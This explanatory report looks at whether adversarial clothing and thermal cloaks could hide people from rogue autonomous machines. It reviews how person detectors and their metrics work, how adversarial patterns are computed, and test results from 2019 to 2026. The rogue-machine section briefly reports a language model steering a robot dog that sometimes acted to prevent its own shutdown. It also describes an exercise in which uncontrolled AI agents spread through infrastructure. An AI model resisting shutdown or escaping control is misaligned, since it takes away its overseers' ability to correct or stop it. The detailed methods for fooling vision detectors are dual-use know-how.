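# Adversarial Camouflage as a Human Defence Against Rogue Autonomous Machines

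## How machines find people, and what a fallback would have to do

Adversarial camouflage is clothing, paint or disguise that makes a machine's vision software miss a person or object that a human would see. Researchers mostly study it as a security flaw for the makers of surveillance cameras and driverless cars to fix. Could people also exploit this flaw to hide from an autonomous machine that threatened them? In BLDGBLOG's *Robot War and the Future of Perceptual Deception*, an essay on architecture and machines, the residents of a city under attack by semi-autonomous robots refit their streets and homes so that the robots get lost.

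A shirt printed with adversarial camouflage would be much cheaper than refitting a city. It would be a fallback for when the off switch, the manufacturer and the authorities have all failed. Whether it would work depends on how machines find people.

### From camera image to final box

A person detector is software that finds people in an image and returns a box and a confidence score for each. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the output of an object detector as a set

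$$\mathcal{D} = \{(b_i, c_i, s_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad b_i = (x_i, y_i, w_i, h_i), \qquad s_i \in [0,1]$$

Here $b_i$ is a rectangle (its position, width and height), $c_i$ is a class such as "person" or "car", and $s_i$ is the confidence score. The software that tracks, steers or aims works from this list. If a person is missing from the list and no other sensor detects them, that software can't take them into account.

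The detector first runs the image through a neural network, which turns the pixels into a coarser grid of numbers representing edges, textures and shapes. It uses that grid to produce candidate boxes. Early two-stage detectors proposed regions first and then classified them; the original R-CNN made about 2,000 proposals per image and could take minutes to process each one. One-stage detectors do both jobs in one pass. An example is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), whose descendants are now the usual choice in industry. Its first version divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes for each cell, giving 98 candidates. It processed 45 images a second, which is fast enough for use on a moving machine.

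Each candidate box gets a score. In that first YOLO, the score for "person" combined the estimated probability that the box held an object with the estimated probability that the object, if there was one, was a person. The detector then discards every box whose score falls below the confidence threshold.

The boxes that pass the threshold usually include several near-identical ones around each person, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with whatever is left. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, teaches the threshold first and suppression second. Some detectors reverse the order, which gives the same result. Newer designs can skip suppression. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe a detector that outputs its final boxes directly,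 though they note that most convolutional detectors still need the extra step.

Suppose a woman stands in a doorway and the detector produces four candidate boxes for "person" (the numbers here are invented). Three are on her, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, and one is on a coat hanging behind her, with a score of 0.12. The detector discards the coat's box because its score is below the threshold of 0.5. The merging step then keeps the 0.91 box and deletes the other two as duplicates, so the output is one person. Now she puts on a shirt with an adversarial pattern, which is a pattern computed to make a particular model, or set of models, give a wrong answer. Her three scores fall to 0.32, 0.27 and 0.11. All are below the threshold, so the detector returns an empty list, just as it would for an empty doorway.

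The camera captured the woman in focus, and the detector drew a box of the right shape around her but scored it too low. The pattern had to lower the scores of all three boxes on her, because she would still be on the list if one had stayed at 0.55.

The threshold is a setting that anyone in control of the software can change quickly. Lowering it to 0.3 would make the software detect the woman again, because her score was 0.32. But *About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) states that a lower threshold produces more false detections as well as fewer misses, and a higher one does the reverse. A driverless car that brakes for every coat and poster is useless, so its makers have a reason to keep the threshold high. That reason may not apply to a machine that hunts people, so success rates measured at 0.5 may not hold against one.

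### What counts as a miss

To score a detector, researchers draw a true box around each person by hand and compare it with the detector's boxes. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Most tests require at least 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a detected box of the same size sits 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 10,000 square pixels out of a combined 30,000. The IoU is then one third, so the detection counts as a miss.

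The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the detector misses the person, under a stated threshold, but studies differ on what counts as a miss. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on roadside pedestrian detectors, counts a failure when the detector gives the wrong class, a score of 0.5 or less, or an IoU of 0.5 or less. These failures are very different for someone in hiding, because a box that is 50 pixels off still indicates that a person is there, and roughly where. *UV-Attack* (2025) argues that the customary IoU threshold of 0.5 had overstated how well earlier attacks worked.

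The confidence threshold affects the result even more directly. Suppose a detector processes ten photographs of someone in a patterned shirt, and its best box on the person scores 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.32, 0.38, 0.46, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.81. At a threshold of 0.3 the detector misses four of the ten, an ASR of 40%. At 0.5 the ASR is 70%, and at 0.7 it is 90%. *CDUPatch* (2025), which tested patterns mostly on images taken from drones, found the same effect with real detectors, as the ASR rose steadily between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. Published ASRs use different thresholds, so a rate means little unless its threshold is known.

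Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes. In a simulation in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), at a threshold of 0.7, the detector missed 4.65% of figures in ordinary clothing, 38.19% in a random pattern and 86.38% in the computed one. Any odd pattern would have achieved a good part of the computed pattern's miss rate, so *AdvScene* (2026) reports the additional failures that a pattern causes alongside the raw failure rate.

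Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) used a stricter control in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They pasted a plain grey square over the person, kept only the images in which the model still detected that person, and measured how often the adversarial pattern then made detection fail. The failure rate ranged from 9.2% to 78.3% across eleven models. The tests were entirely digital, with no printed patterns or filmed people.

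The breakdown of the failures matters more here than the totals. Five of the eleven models were vision-language models, which take an image and a written request ("locate the person") and write out the coordinates of a box, with no confidence score to threshold. Three of the five almost never returned an empty answer; when the pattern worked, they put the box in the wrong place. Other models sometimes put the box on the pattern itself. On street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle, the larger version of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, failed on 40.2% of the images that passed the control, and in 18.0% it put the box on the pattern. In nearly half of its failures, then, the detector still marked an object on the wearer's body, which is hardly a success for someone trying not to be found.

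Average precision (AP) is the other common number, a summary score for a detector's accuracy. It needs two ingredients. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the people that it finds. Rank all boxes from the highest score to the lowest, go down the ranking, and note precision $P_n$ and recall $R_n$ after each box. Then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

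which is the area under the curve of precision against recall; *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) averages it over several IoU thresholds. Camouflage lowers AP and a good defence restores it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found an average AP for people of about 31% when eleven undefended detectors faced adversarial patches, that is, patterns confined to one area such as a printed square.

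AP covers the whole range of thresholds, so nobody can improve it by picking a convenient one, but it can stay high even when a pattern hides its wearer. Suppose a detector draws correct boxes around three people, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one false box with a score of 0.4. The AP is 1. If the third person then puts on a pattern and their score drops from 0.7 to 0.3, below the false box, the AP falls only to 0.92, although a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now misses that person. This is one reason to report ASR as well as AP. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) uses AP for its digital tests and ASR for its physical ones, in which two people in printed clothes turned in circles before a camera and the researchers took evenly spaced frames from the video.

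### What the wearer knows about the model

Anyone who computes a pattern needs something to compute it against, and how much they have to work with matters a great deal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by what they know.

In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training. They can calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the score and keep changing the pattern to lower it. "Black-box" attackers have little or no such knowledge. Some can still query the model with images, see what it returns, and improve the pattern by trial and error. Those who can't must compute a pattern against models they do have and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works against a model it was not computed for. NIST uses "grey-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's structure but not its learned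 numbers.

Most of the striking results come from white-box tests. Liang and colleagues ran no other kind, and Zheng and colleagues built their collection of patches in the white-box setting because they wanted to see the worst case for a detector, which is the best case for the person hiding from it. A family with an unfamiliar machine in the street has no copy of its software, and they could query it only by stepping into view to see what it does. Their chances are somewhat better if the machine is of a common type and runs a detector that anyone can download, but they would have to know that beforehand.

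### Camouflage for eyes and camouflage for software

Ordinary camouflage hides things from human and animal vision by making them resemble their surroundings. According to *MirrorNet* (2020), the word first described animals that hide this way to hunt or to avoid hunters, and armies later adopted the technique. *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023) measures camouflage by how closely an object matches its background and how visible its outline is, and a score built from these agrees well with human rankings. Armies are still refining it. *In Arctic, US Army researchers test camo that could adapt* (Seck, 2026) reports on an attempt to imitate the Arctic fox, which is white in winter and brown in summer.

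An adversarial pattern need not resemble its surroundings. It can be so garish that a bystander would spot the wearer at once. Its effect depends on a model's particular parameters, so it may do nothing to another model or to a human guard.

An out-of-distribution disguise also works on software. It is an appearance unlike the detector's training images, chosen without any calculation against the model. The vivid stripes on Russian military trucks in Ukraine are the best-known recent case. In *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026), the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution" for the AI on Ukrainian drones, and adds that any one paint job would work only for a short time.

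These categories overlap. Software can miss a well-camouflaged soldier for the same reason a sentry does, and a computed pattern is usually also an unfamiliar sight. The distinction is still useful because each category requires different preparation. Ordinary camouflage requires knowledge of the landscape, an adversarial pattern requires a suitable model to compute against, and an unfamiliar appearance requires a reasonable guess about what the training images left out.

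### Three kinds of rogue machine

In this report, a rogue machine is an autonomous machine that acts against the people around it because of a malfunction, hostile control or its own aims. Hiding means something different in each case.

A malfunctioning machine is broken or in a situation it cannot handle. BLDGBLOG discusses a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot could not tell the white side of a lorry from the bright sky behind it. The car had to detect the lorry to avoid it, so camouflage on the lorry would have made a crash more likely. Hiding helps against a malfunction only if the fault makes the machine approach people or harm them once it has found them, as with a guard robot that mistakes residents for intruders.

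A machine under hostile control may be doing exactly what its controller intends, whether that is an enemy who built it for the purpose or a criminal who broke into it. Being unseen is clearly useful here. But a person may also be watching the video, and a shirt that stops the software from detecting the wearer doesn't hide the wearer from that person.

A machine with aims of its own has no such person behind it. This case is the most speculative, though there are small precedents. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model controlling a robot dog that sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. On a much larger scale, RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked players in the roles of senior US security officials to respond to a global cyberattack. The attackers turned out to be uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's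 digital infrastructure "without known motives". A machine with its own aims might be able to retrain or replace its own detector, which neither a broken car nor a hijacked drone would do unaided.

### Four tests for a fallback

Camouflage has to pass four tests before it deserves the name of fallback.

A fallback has to work against an unknown model, because people under threat will rarely know which detector a machine runs, let alone its threshold. A pattern that works only against the model it was optimised for doesn't meet this requirement, however high its attack success rate.

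A fallback has to work for long enough to matter. Attack success rate (ASR) is measured on single images, but a machine captures many images every second. If a pattern beat the detector in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of staying unseen for one second at 45 frames per second would be below 1%. The true odds are better, because neighbouring frames look alike and many systems wait for several detections before they react, but they are still far below 90%. The pattern also has to keep working for weeks and months, and it may not survive the next software update.

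Ordinary people must be able to have a fallback ready. That rules out anything that requires a laboratory, a copy of the enemy's software or new computation on the day, and favours things people already have at home.

Lastly, a fallback that fails must not leave people worse off than if they had never used it. Someone who trusts a camouflage shirt may cross open ground instead of staying behind a wall. A loud pattern can attract a human operator's attention. Someone whom a rogue machine cannot detect is probably also hard to detect for a self-driving car that is working properly.

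The evidence for judging camouflage against these tests is indirect. Most of it comes from ordinary detectors, tested in simulations, laboratories and occasionally on the street. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, for example, Koebler (2026) watched Simon Weckert's patterned shirt being used against surveillance software. Some evidence comes from war, where machines are actually searching for the striped trucks that Chapple describes, but nobody runs controlled comparisons there. The exercises on runaway AI deal with government decisions and have little to do with hiding. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and specialised AI tools, all ways to stop the system rather than hide from it. Nobody appears to have published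 a trial of camouflage against any of the three kinds of rogue machine.

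## Printed patterns that hide people from cameras

The detector dropped the woman in the doorway from its list because the pattern on her shirt pushed three scores below the threshold. A computer creates such a pattern through a long series of small changes, most of which lower a real detector's score a little.

### How a computer finds the pattern

Engineers train a detector by showing it labelled images and adjusting the numbers inside it until its boxes are right. They can compute a pattern that hides people by keeping those numbers fixed and adjusting the pattern's pixels instead. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) appears to have been the first paper to do this for people. Its program starts with a square of random colours, pastes it onto the people in a batch of photographs, and records how confidently the detector still finds each person. Because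 the program has full access to the detector, it can calculate which colour change in each pixel would lower that confidence. It adjusts all the pixels slightly at once, then repeats the process with the updated square on the next batch. Nobody has to mark the people by hand, because the program uses the detector's own boxes to place the square.

A square that works in one photograph may fail once someone has printed it, tilted it and carried it into the shade. So each time the program pastes the square, it randomly turns it a little, resizes it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. A pattern can do well on average only if it works under most of these conditions.

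Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, wrote the aim down in a form that fits most of the later work. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f\big(x_i^{t}\big)\right]+\lambda\,g(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $M$ is the number of images, and $x_i^{t}$ is the $i$-th image with the pattern on the person's clothes, under a random variation $t$ of conditions such as lighting, position and angle. The function $f$ gives the highest score of any "person" box in that image, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages this score over the variations. The computer searches for the pattern that minimizes the sum.

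The formula uses the highest score because a single remaining box is enough to reveal the wearer. Once the pattern has lowered the top box's score below another's, the next changes target the box that now scores highest.

The averaging stops the pattern from specialising in one condition. In an invented example, one pattern lowers the score to 0.05 in sunlight but leaves it at 0.85 in shade, while another gives 0.30 in both. The averages are 0.45 and 0.30, so the formula favours the second pattern, which would also hide its wearer in both conditions at a threshold of 0.5.

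The smoothness penalty $g$ adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.2, and a row with 0, 1 and 0 adds 2. Without the penalty, the computer tends to produce fine speckle, which a printer smears and a camera a few metres away can't resolve. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much hiding power to give up for smoothness. Thys and colleagues added a third term that penalises colours outside a printer's range. Xu and colleagues measured how colours shift in printing and applied the same shift when pasting the pattern.

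How well a printed pattern hides someone depends on which of the detector's scores it is designed to lower. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, gives each box one score for containing any object and another for that object being a person. When they lowered only the "person" score, YOLOv2 still found 77.58% of the people, and the box tended to change its label instead of disappearing, which left the person detected as some other object. When they lowered the product of the two scores, one of the patterns came out looking like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" score seemed to overpower the "person" score. Lowering the object score alone hid people best, cutting the share found to 26.46%.

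### Why detectors have this weakness

A detector learns from photographs which pixel patterns go with the label "person". Training rewards any cue that improves accuracy, whether or not a human would notice it. Some cues, like a head on a pair of shoulders, are hard to disrupt, but others may be faint textures that happen to go with people in the training images, and a small change of colour can erase or reverse them.

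The best-known version of this idea dates from 2019. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made it precise for a classifier that chooses between two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. (An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer.) A feature is any function $\phi(x)$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

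$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot\phi(x)\right]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $r$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{r}\ y\cdot\phi(x+r)\right]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

A useful feature that fails this stricter test is called non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause errors.

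To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to humans. For each picture, they picked a new label at random and changed the picture faintly until a standard classifier gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. If the faint changes had been meaningless noise, the classifier should have learned almost nothing about real cats. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the correct labels. In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that everything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, and the classifier still got 43.7% right.

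They also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a classifier that resists attack. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier that was also considerably resistant. So at least part of the weakness comes from the training images, and better engineering of the network alone may not remove it.

A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store what they have learned. Each feature in a network corresponds to a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This spillover is normally too small to matter. But suppose the feature for "person" overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each, and an attacker changes each of the 200 by 0.1 in the direction that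 weakens "person". The "person" feature then falls by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to switch it off.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable to attack because they pack in more features than they have dimensions. They used miniature networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and controlled the crowding by changing how often each feature occurred. The more crowded networks were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer correctly on attacked images, reduced the crowding. It seemed to do the same in ResNet18, a real image classifier, though they could measure this only indirectly. They couldn't control the crowding in ResNet18 to see whether it made attacks easier, so the evidence is weaker for real networks. They say the field still has no widely accepted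 explanation for why these attacks work.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they are less crowded. On a synthetic dataset with non-robust features chosen in advance, the network dropped exactly those. This account may well be compatible with an older geometric one, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), in which natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images and adversarial changes mostly push an image off that surface.

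The right explanation matters to someone who wants to hide because it affects which machines a pattern will work on. Two models that learned from similar photographs have probably picked up similar non-robust features, so a pattern computed against one has some chance of working on the other. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this. Attacks computed for another model worked most often on the network designs that had learned most from the wrongly labelled pictures. But they conceded that adversarial examples can have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some use no feature of the data at all and exploit "bugs or blind spots" in one particular set of learned numbers. A pattern of that sort would probably stop working as soon as the maker retrained the model. None of the clothing studies below distinguishes between these two kinds of pattern.

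Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and from changes too faint to notice, whereas a patterned shirt is large and conspicuous. Covering body cues that a detector needs explains only a small part of the drop in detection. When Thys and colleagues put a patch of random noise in the same position as their computed one, YOLOv2 still detected 87.14% of the people, compared with 26.46% for the computed patch.

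### From a held card to camouflage clothes

Any wearer would still face the same failures that designers of adversarial clothing encountered from 2019 to 2023, although those garments and the detectors they were meant to fool are now old by the standards of this field.

Before 2019, researchers had hidden stop signs from cameras. Stop signs all look alike, but people differ in build, clothing and pose, so Thys and colleagues computed their patch using photographs of many different people. They printed it on a card for someone to hold in front of the body and filmed the result. They reported that the patch seemed to work quite well if the card was in the right place, but published no success rate for the film.

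When Xu and colleagues computed a patch by the 2019 method and printed it on a T-shirt, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. Unlike cardboard, cloth wrinkles and stretches as people move, so they filmed a person walking in a shirt with a checkerboard print, tracked how the squares shifted, and added that kind of distortion to the random variations in the formula. The new shirt had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% in digital tests and 57% when people wore it in front of a camera. A version without the wrinkle model managed 37%, so modelling wrinkles accounts for about half of the improvement over the older patch. Against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, the new shirt's ASR was 47% in the physical tests. All of these figures use a detection threshold of 0.7, which favours the shirt's results.

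The shirt's success rate dropped sharply when the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera, and it was 32% when the wearer sat down. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues named the problem with viewing angle the segment-missing problem: a camera off to one side captures only part of the pattern, which may not fool the detector. Tiling the patch across the fabric only partly solves this, because the camera then captures parts of several copies. In their digital test on YOLOv2, the intact 2019 patch lowered average precision (AP) to 0.352, but randomly cut pieces of the tiled patch lowered it only to 0.827.

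One solution is a texture that works wherever it is cut. The program that generated it repeatedly cut out random pieces and required each piece to lower the detector's scores by itself. Pieces of the finished texture held average precision (AP) to 0.362, about as low as the intact patch did. A tailor made the cloth into T-shirts, skirts and dresses, and three people wearing them turned in a full circle, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path outside. On YOLOv2, the mean attack success rate (ASR) over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 was 74.3%, compared with 8.7% for a texture of random colours. Dresses scored 89.3% and skirts 28.7%, presumably because a dress presents more of the texture to the camera.

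A year later, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023), by the same lead author, cast doubt on the result. It found that the texture's success depended heavily on how closely a box had to fit to count as a detection. In a digital test on Faster R-CNN, the texture's ASR was 99.98% when a detection required an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, but 21.73% at an IoU of 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. The detector nearly always put a box somewhere on the wearer, but the box fitted badly.

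The texture was also garish. Hu and colleagues limited their new design to the blotches and few colours of ordinary digital camouflage, which people already wear in the street. They computed it on 3D models of clothed bodies to account for how cloth hangs and meets at the seams. When 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, the new design scored 4.89, and two ordinary designs scored 5.05 and 6.08.

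Three actors wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, turning in front of the camera as before. Against Faster R-CNN, with an IoU of only 0.1 needed for a detection, the clothes had an attack success rate of 85.94%. Random camouflage had a rate of 0%, and camouflage computed without simulating the distortion of the cloth reached 19.27%. The difference between the two computed designs is striking, since both were computed in a similar way against the same detector. But the 192 frames for each garment came from six short videos, and the actors were all in their mid-twenties and between 175 and 178 cm tall, so the test doesn't show how well the clothes would work on a child.

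### Why a test needs a control garment

An 86% success rate is impressive only if the detector would otherwise have found the wearer. Filming someone in a plain garment, in the same place and from the same angles, shows how often the detector misses people without the pattern.

To show whether computing a camouflage pattern was worthwhile, a test needs to compare it with a random pattern rather than a plain garment, because any busy print might confuse the detector to some extent. Random camouflage is an especially good control because it shares the computed pattern's style and differs mainly in the arrangement of the blotches. When one scores 0% and the other 85.94%, the arrangement must be responsible.

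Xu and colleagues used a different control in their digital tests. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the person in the patterned shirt but found a companion in normal clothes. This excluded frames in which the detector missed everybody, though a loud shirt of any design might still have passed this test.

A household could have a random print ready tomorrow, because making one takes no computing and no copy of the machine's software. If it worked even half as well as a computed pattern, it would be the better fallback. In the thermal simulation described earlier, a random pattern worked nearly half as well. Random patterns printed on clothes have done far worse against ordinary cameras, at least in the physical tests of 2022 and 2023.

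### Clothing since 2025

Every design up to this point came from a formula that averages over separate images, and an average can conceal a bad moment. Take a pattern that gives scores of 0.02 and 0.56 in two frames of a video (again invented). Its average is 0.29, slightly better than that of a pattern with 0.30 in both frames, yet a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds the wearer in the second frame. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore computed their patterns over whole simulated walks, with cloth that swings and folds, and gave the most weight to the worst frames:

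$$L_{\text{seq}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,L(x_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}$$

Here $L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence that frame $t$ contains a person, and $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight the worst frames get. At $\gamma=0$ all frames count equally. At $\gamma=3$ the pattern with confidences of 0.02 and 0.56 has a weighted score of 0.47, which is worse than the steady pattern's unchanged 0.30.

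The outfit is a shirt, trousers and a hat. Zhou and colleagues computed its patterns against YOLOv3, starting from photographs of Southeast Asian garments so that the result would still look like something a person might wear. They had the clothes made and filmed 48 clips of about three seconds for each version of the outfit, half indoors and half outdoors, with the wearer at every angle to a camera above head height. They do not state how many people wore the clothes.

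YOLOv3 missed the wearer in an average of 86.2% of frames at a threshold of 0.3, which is harder on the clothes than most tests. The clothes were less effective against four detectors that had not been used to compute the pattern, with the lowest rate, 62.8%, on Deformable DETR. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every frame in only 39.6% of clips. A machine that reacts to a single detection would therefore have found the wearer within three seconds in most clips, even using the detector the clothes were designed to fool.

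The comparison garments in the filmed tests were all reduced versions of the same outfit. Without the hat, the evasion rate fell from 86.2% to 61.7%, perhaps because the head is a strong cue for a person. A version computed frame by frame reached 71.3% but escaped detection throughout in only 4.2% of clips, so weighting the worst frames worked as intended. A version computed without realistic cloth reached 56.6%. The tests included no plain or randomly patterned garment, so they don't show how much of the 86.2% was due to the pattern. Most of it probably was, because in the 2022 tests by Hu and colleagues, YOLOv3 never missed a person wearing their random texture. But their camera stood at chest height, and detectors can behave quite differently when the camera looks down on people.

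Older designs worked less well from the new viewpoint. In Zhou and colleagues' digital tests, with raised cameras and the lower threshold, the 2023 camouflage had an ASR of 40.8% on YOLOv3, compared with the 94.53% its designers had measured on the same detector.

In August 2026, Wang, Long and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, presented another camouflage pattern in *AdvTiles*. They argue that a fold or an arm across the chest can spoil the 2023 design because its program computed the camouflage as one piece. Their pattern consists of small tiles. Their program chooses how each tile looks and where it goes, with the aim that every part of the garment keeps some effect by itself.

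AdvTiles had a reported average ASR of 86.2% in digital tests against ten detectors, including Faster R-CNN, two DETR models and several generations of YOLO up to YOLO26. (The walking outfit's identical 86.2% is a coincidence, and came from film and a single detector.) In the most detailed comparison, a digital test on YOLOv5, AdvTiles reached 97.5% and the 2023 camouflage 73.6%. The 2019 patch, at 12.6%, did no better than random camouflage, at 12.8%.

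When Wang and colleagues repeated the older patterns over the whole outfit, the 2019 patch rose to 62.1% and the 2022 texture reached 96.9%, almost the same as AdvTiles. Covering the whole body seems to have mattered at least as much as refining the pattern. AdvTiles performs about as well as the 2022 texture but looks like army surplus clothing, which is useful if people are nearby as well as machines.

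A control figure from a single angle can also be misleading. In these tests, random camouflage hid the simulated wearer in 24.0% of images from the front but 49.3% from the side, about half of the 96.1% that AdvTiles scored from the side.

In the physical tests, pedestrians wore AdvTiles clothing, the 2023 camouflage or ordinary camouflage and appeared side by side, indoors and outdoors. AdvTiles stayed above 90% at most viewing angles, while the 2023 design's results varied widely with the angle. Ordinary camouflage, which served as the control, had almost no effect. The main text gives neither an overall physical average nor the number of wearers. Each earlier design, from the held card to the 2023 camouflage, did much worse in a later paper's tests than in its own, so the figures for AdvTiles may well fall too.

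## Clothing that changes a person's heat image

Printed patterns work through colour, which a thermal camera doesn't record. Someone in the best printed camouflage would probably show up as a warm figure against a cooler wall, much like anyone else. Thermal cameras also work in complete darkness, so anyone hiding from a machine that carries one has to change how their body heat appears.

### What a thermal camera measures

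Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it warms up. A thermal camera measures this radiation and turns it into a grey image in which warmer surfaces usually look brighter. The Stefan–Boltzmann law relates the radiation to the temperature:

$$M=\varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

Here $M$ is the power that each square metre of the surface radiates, $T$ is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and $\sigma$ is a constant, $5.67\times10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity $\varepsilon$ compares the surface with a perfect emitter at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. *The effect of constitutive pigmentation on the measured emissivity of human skin* (Charlton, Stanley and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.98 as the accepted value for skin, and *Noncontact Body Temperature Measurement* states that the value is about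 the same for every skin colour. Most clothing and most building materials also have values close to 1, but bare metal has a much lower one.

Since most everyday surfaces have similar emissivities, the contrast in a thermal image comes mainly from temperature. In a room at 20 °C, bare skin is at about 33 °C and the outside of a person's clothes at about 28 °C. If all three have an emissivity of 0.98, the wall radiates 410 watts per square metre, the clothes 457 and the skin 488. The clothes are about 11% brighter than the wall, and the face about 19%. These percentages are rough because they cover all wavelengths, and a camera records only some of them. If the wall warmed up to 33 °C on a summer afternoon, the face would hardly stand out.

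A surface can also look cool without being cool. An opaque surface reflects whatever share of the radiation it doesn't absorb, and a poor emitter is a poor absorber, so a low-emissivity coat acts partly as a mirror. The camera then receives

$$M_{\text{camera}}=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_s^4$$

where $T_s$ is the temperature of whatever the coat reflects. Take an invented coat with an emissivity of 0.1 and a surface at 28 °C. Indoors it reflects walls at 20 °C, and the camera receives 424 watts per square metre from the coat and 419 from the wall behind it, which is an excellent match. Now put the wearer outside, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C, and leave the coat and the ground at the same temperatures as before. The coat drops to 256 and the ground only to 415. Ordinary clothes would have been 47 brighter than the ground; the coat is 159 darker.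 It has made the wearer more than three times as conspicuous.

### Removing the contrast or rearranging it

Clothing can change a person's heat image in two ways. Thermal cloaking, the infrared version of ordinary camouflage, tries to remove the contrast between the person and the background. When it works, it should hide the person from any detector and from a human watching the screen. An adversarial heat pattern keeps the contrast but rearranges it into warm and cool patches that make a particular detector miss the person. A human looking at the same image would presumably still recognise a person.

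Cloaking is the more attractive of the two for people who don't know what software a machine runs, because it doesn't have to be computed against a particular model. But the body still has to shed its heat. An adult has about two square metres of skin, so the person in the 20 °C room loses over 90 watts by radiation alone. A cloak that blocks this radiation traps the heat, which warms the wearer and eventually the cloak, or lets it out through the openings. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* that insulation and active cooling usually can't hide a person's heat completely, if only because people have to breathe.

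More advanced technology doesn't obviously solve this problem. *Невидимість стала ближчою* (2026), a news report by the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2, describes a three-dimensional thermal cloak developed by engineers in the United States and Denmark. The cloak guides heat around a hidden object, so that a thermal camera records the same temperatures as if nothing were there. In tests, the engineers placed it between a hot zone and a cold one, and the inside stayed at a steady temperature. But so far the cloak handles only heat from outside, and a living person would produce heat inside it.

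### Cloaks under drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use thermal cloaks, and drones search for the wearers day and night. This is the nearest thing to a field trial, but in most reports from the war a human operator is watching the drone's video. The reports can show whether a cloak reduces contrast, but they provide little evidence of how it affects person-detection software.

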